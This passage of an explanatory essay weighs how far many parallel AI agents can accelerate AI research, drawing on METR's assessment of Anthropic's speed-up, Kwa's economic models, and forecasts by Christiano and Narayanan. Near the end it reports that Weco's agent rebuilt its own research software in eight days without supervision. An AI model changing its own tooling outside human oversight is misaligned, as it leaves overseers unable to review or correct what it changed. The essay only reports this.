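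Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling directly. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They would see how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly duplicate the others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Keeping the problem and period fixed would help separate the effect of duplication from that of new ideas getting harder to find, since historical data combine the two.

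### Better copies through better research

Research by a million copies can make the next model more intelligent, even though working in parallel does not make the copies themselves more intelligent. A company can then run copies of the new model, so faster research could lead to results that no number of copies of the old model would reach in practice.

The best evidence that AI research by AI already has this effect comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The data included unreleased models' scores and spending on running agents, and the researchers also interviewed about 15 staff.

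METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. This index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the assessment as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

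METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research (about 80 per cent, though this estimate is very uncertain). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The index shares a weakness with Naam's curves because it measures benchmark scores. METR itself warns, Infobae reports, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The public can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removals in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research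 group says*, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

Other measures from inside the company are larger but harder to interpret. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

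Kwa (2026) tried to convert the figure for code into a figure for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. If research output grew as the square root of the amount of code, for example, it would be 2.8 times as high. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

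None of this shows how much the number of copies contributed. Anthropic had both more agents and better ones, and staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers instead of working on its own. If AI had made the company's effective research workforce four times as large, a doubled pace would imply a λ of 0.5, and if the workforce had grown tenfold, λ would be 0.3. The assessment is good evidence that AI labour can lead to better models sooner, but it can't settle the dispute between Ord, Naam and the optimists about what the millionth copy adds.

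METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the research from accelerating further in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of several possible bottlenecks had changed as it received more detailed information. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything.

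The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI can improve itself to that extent "simply by hill climbing at scale", according to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Hill climbing means making many changes and keeping those that raise a score, work that many copies can easily share. The company Weco reported in July 2026 that its agent had rebuilt its own research software in eight days without supervision. Narayanan thinks judgement and creativity set tighter limits, but he is very open to the possibility that those limits will shift quickly.
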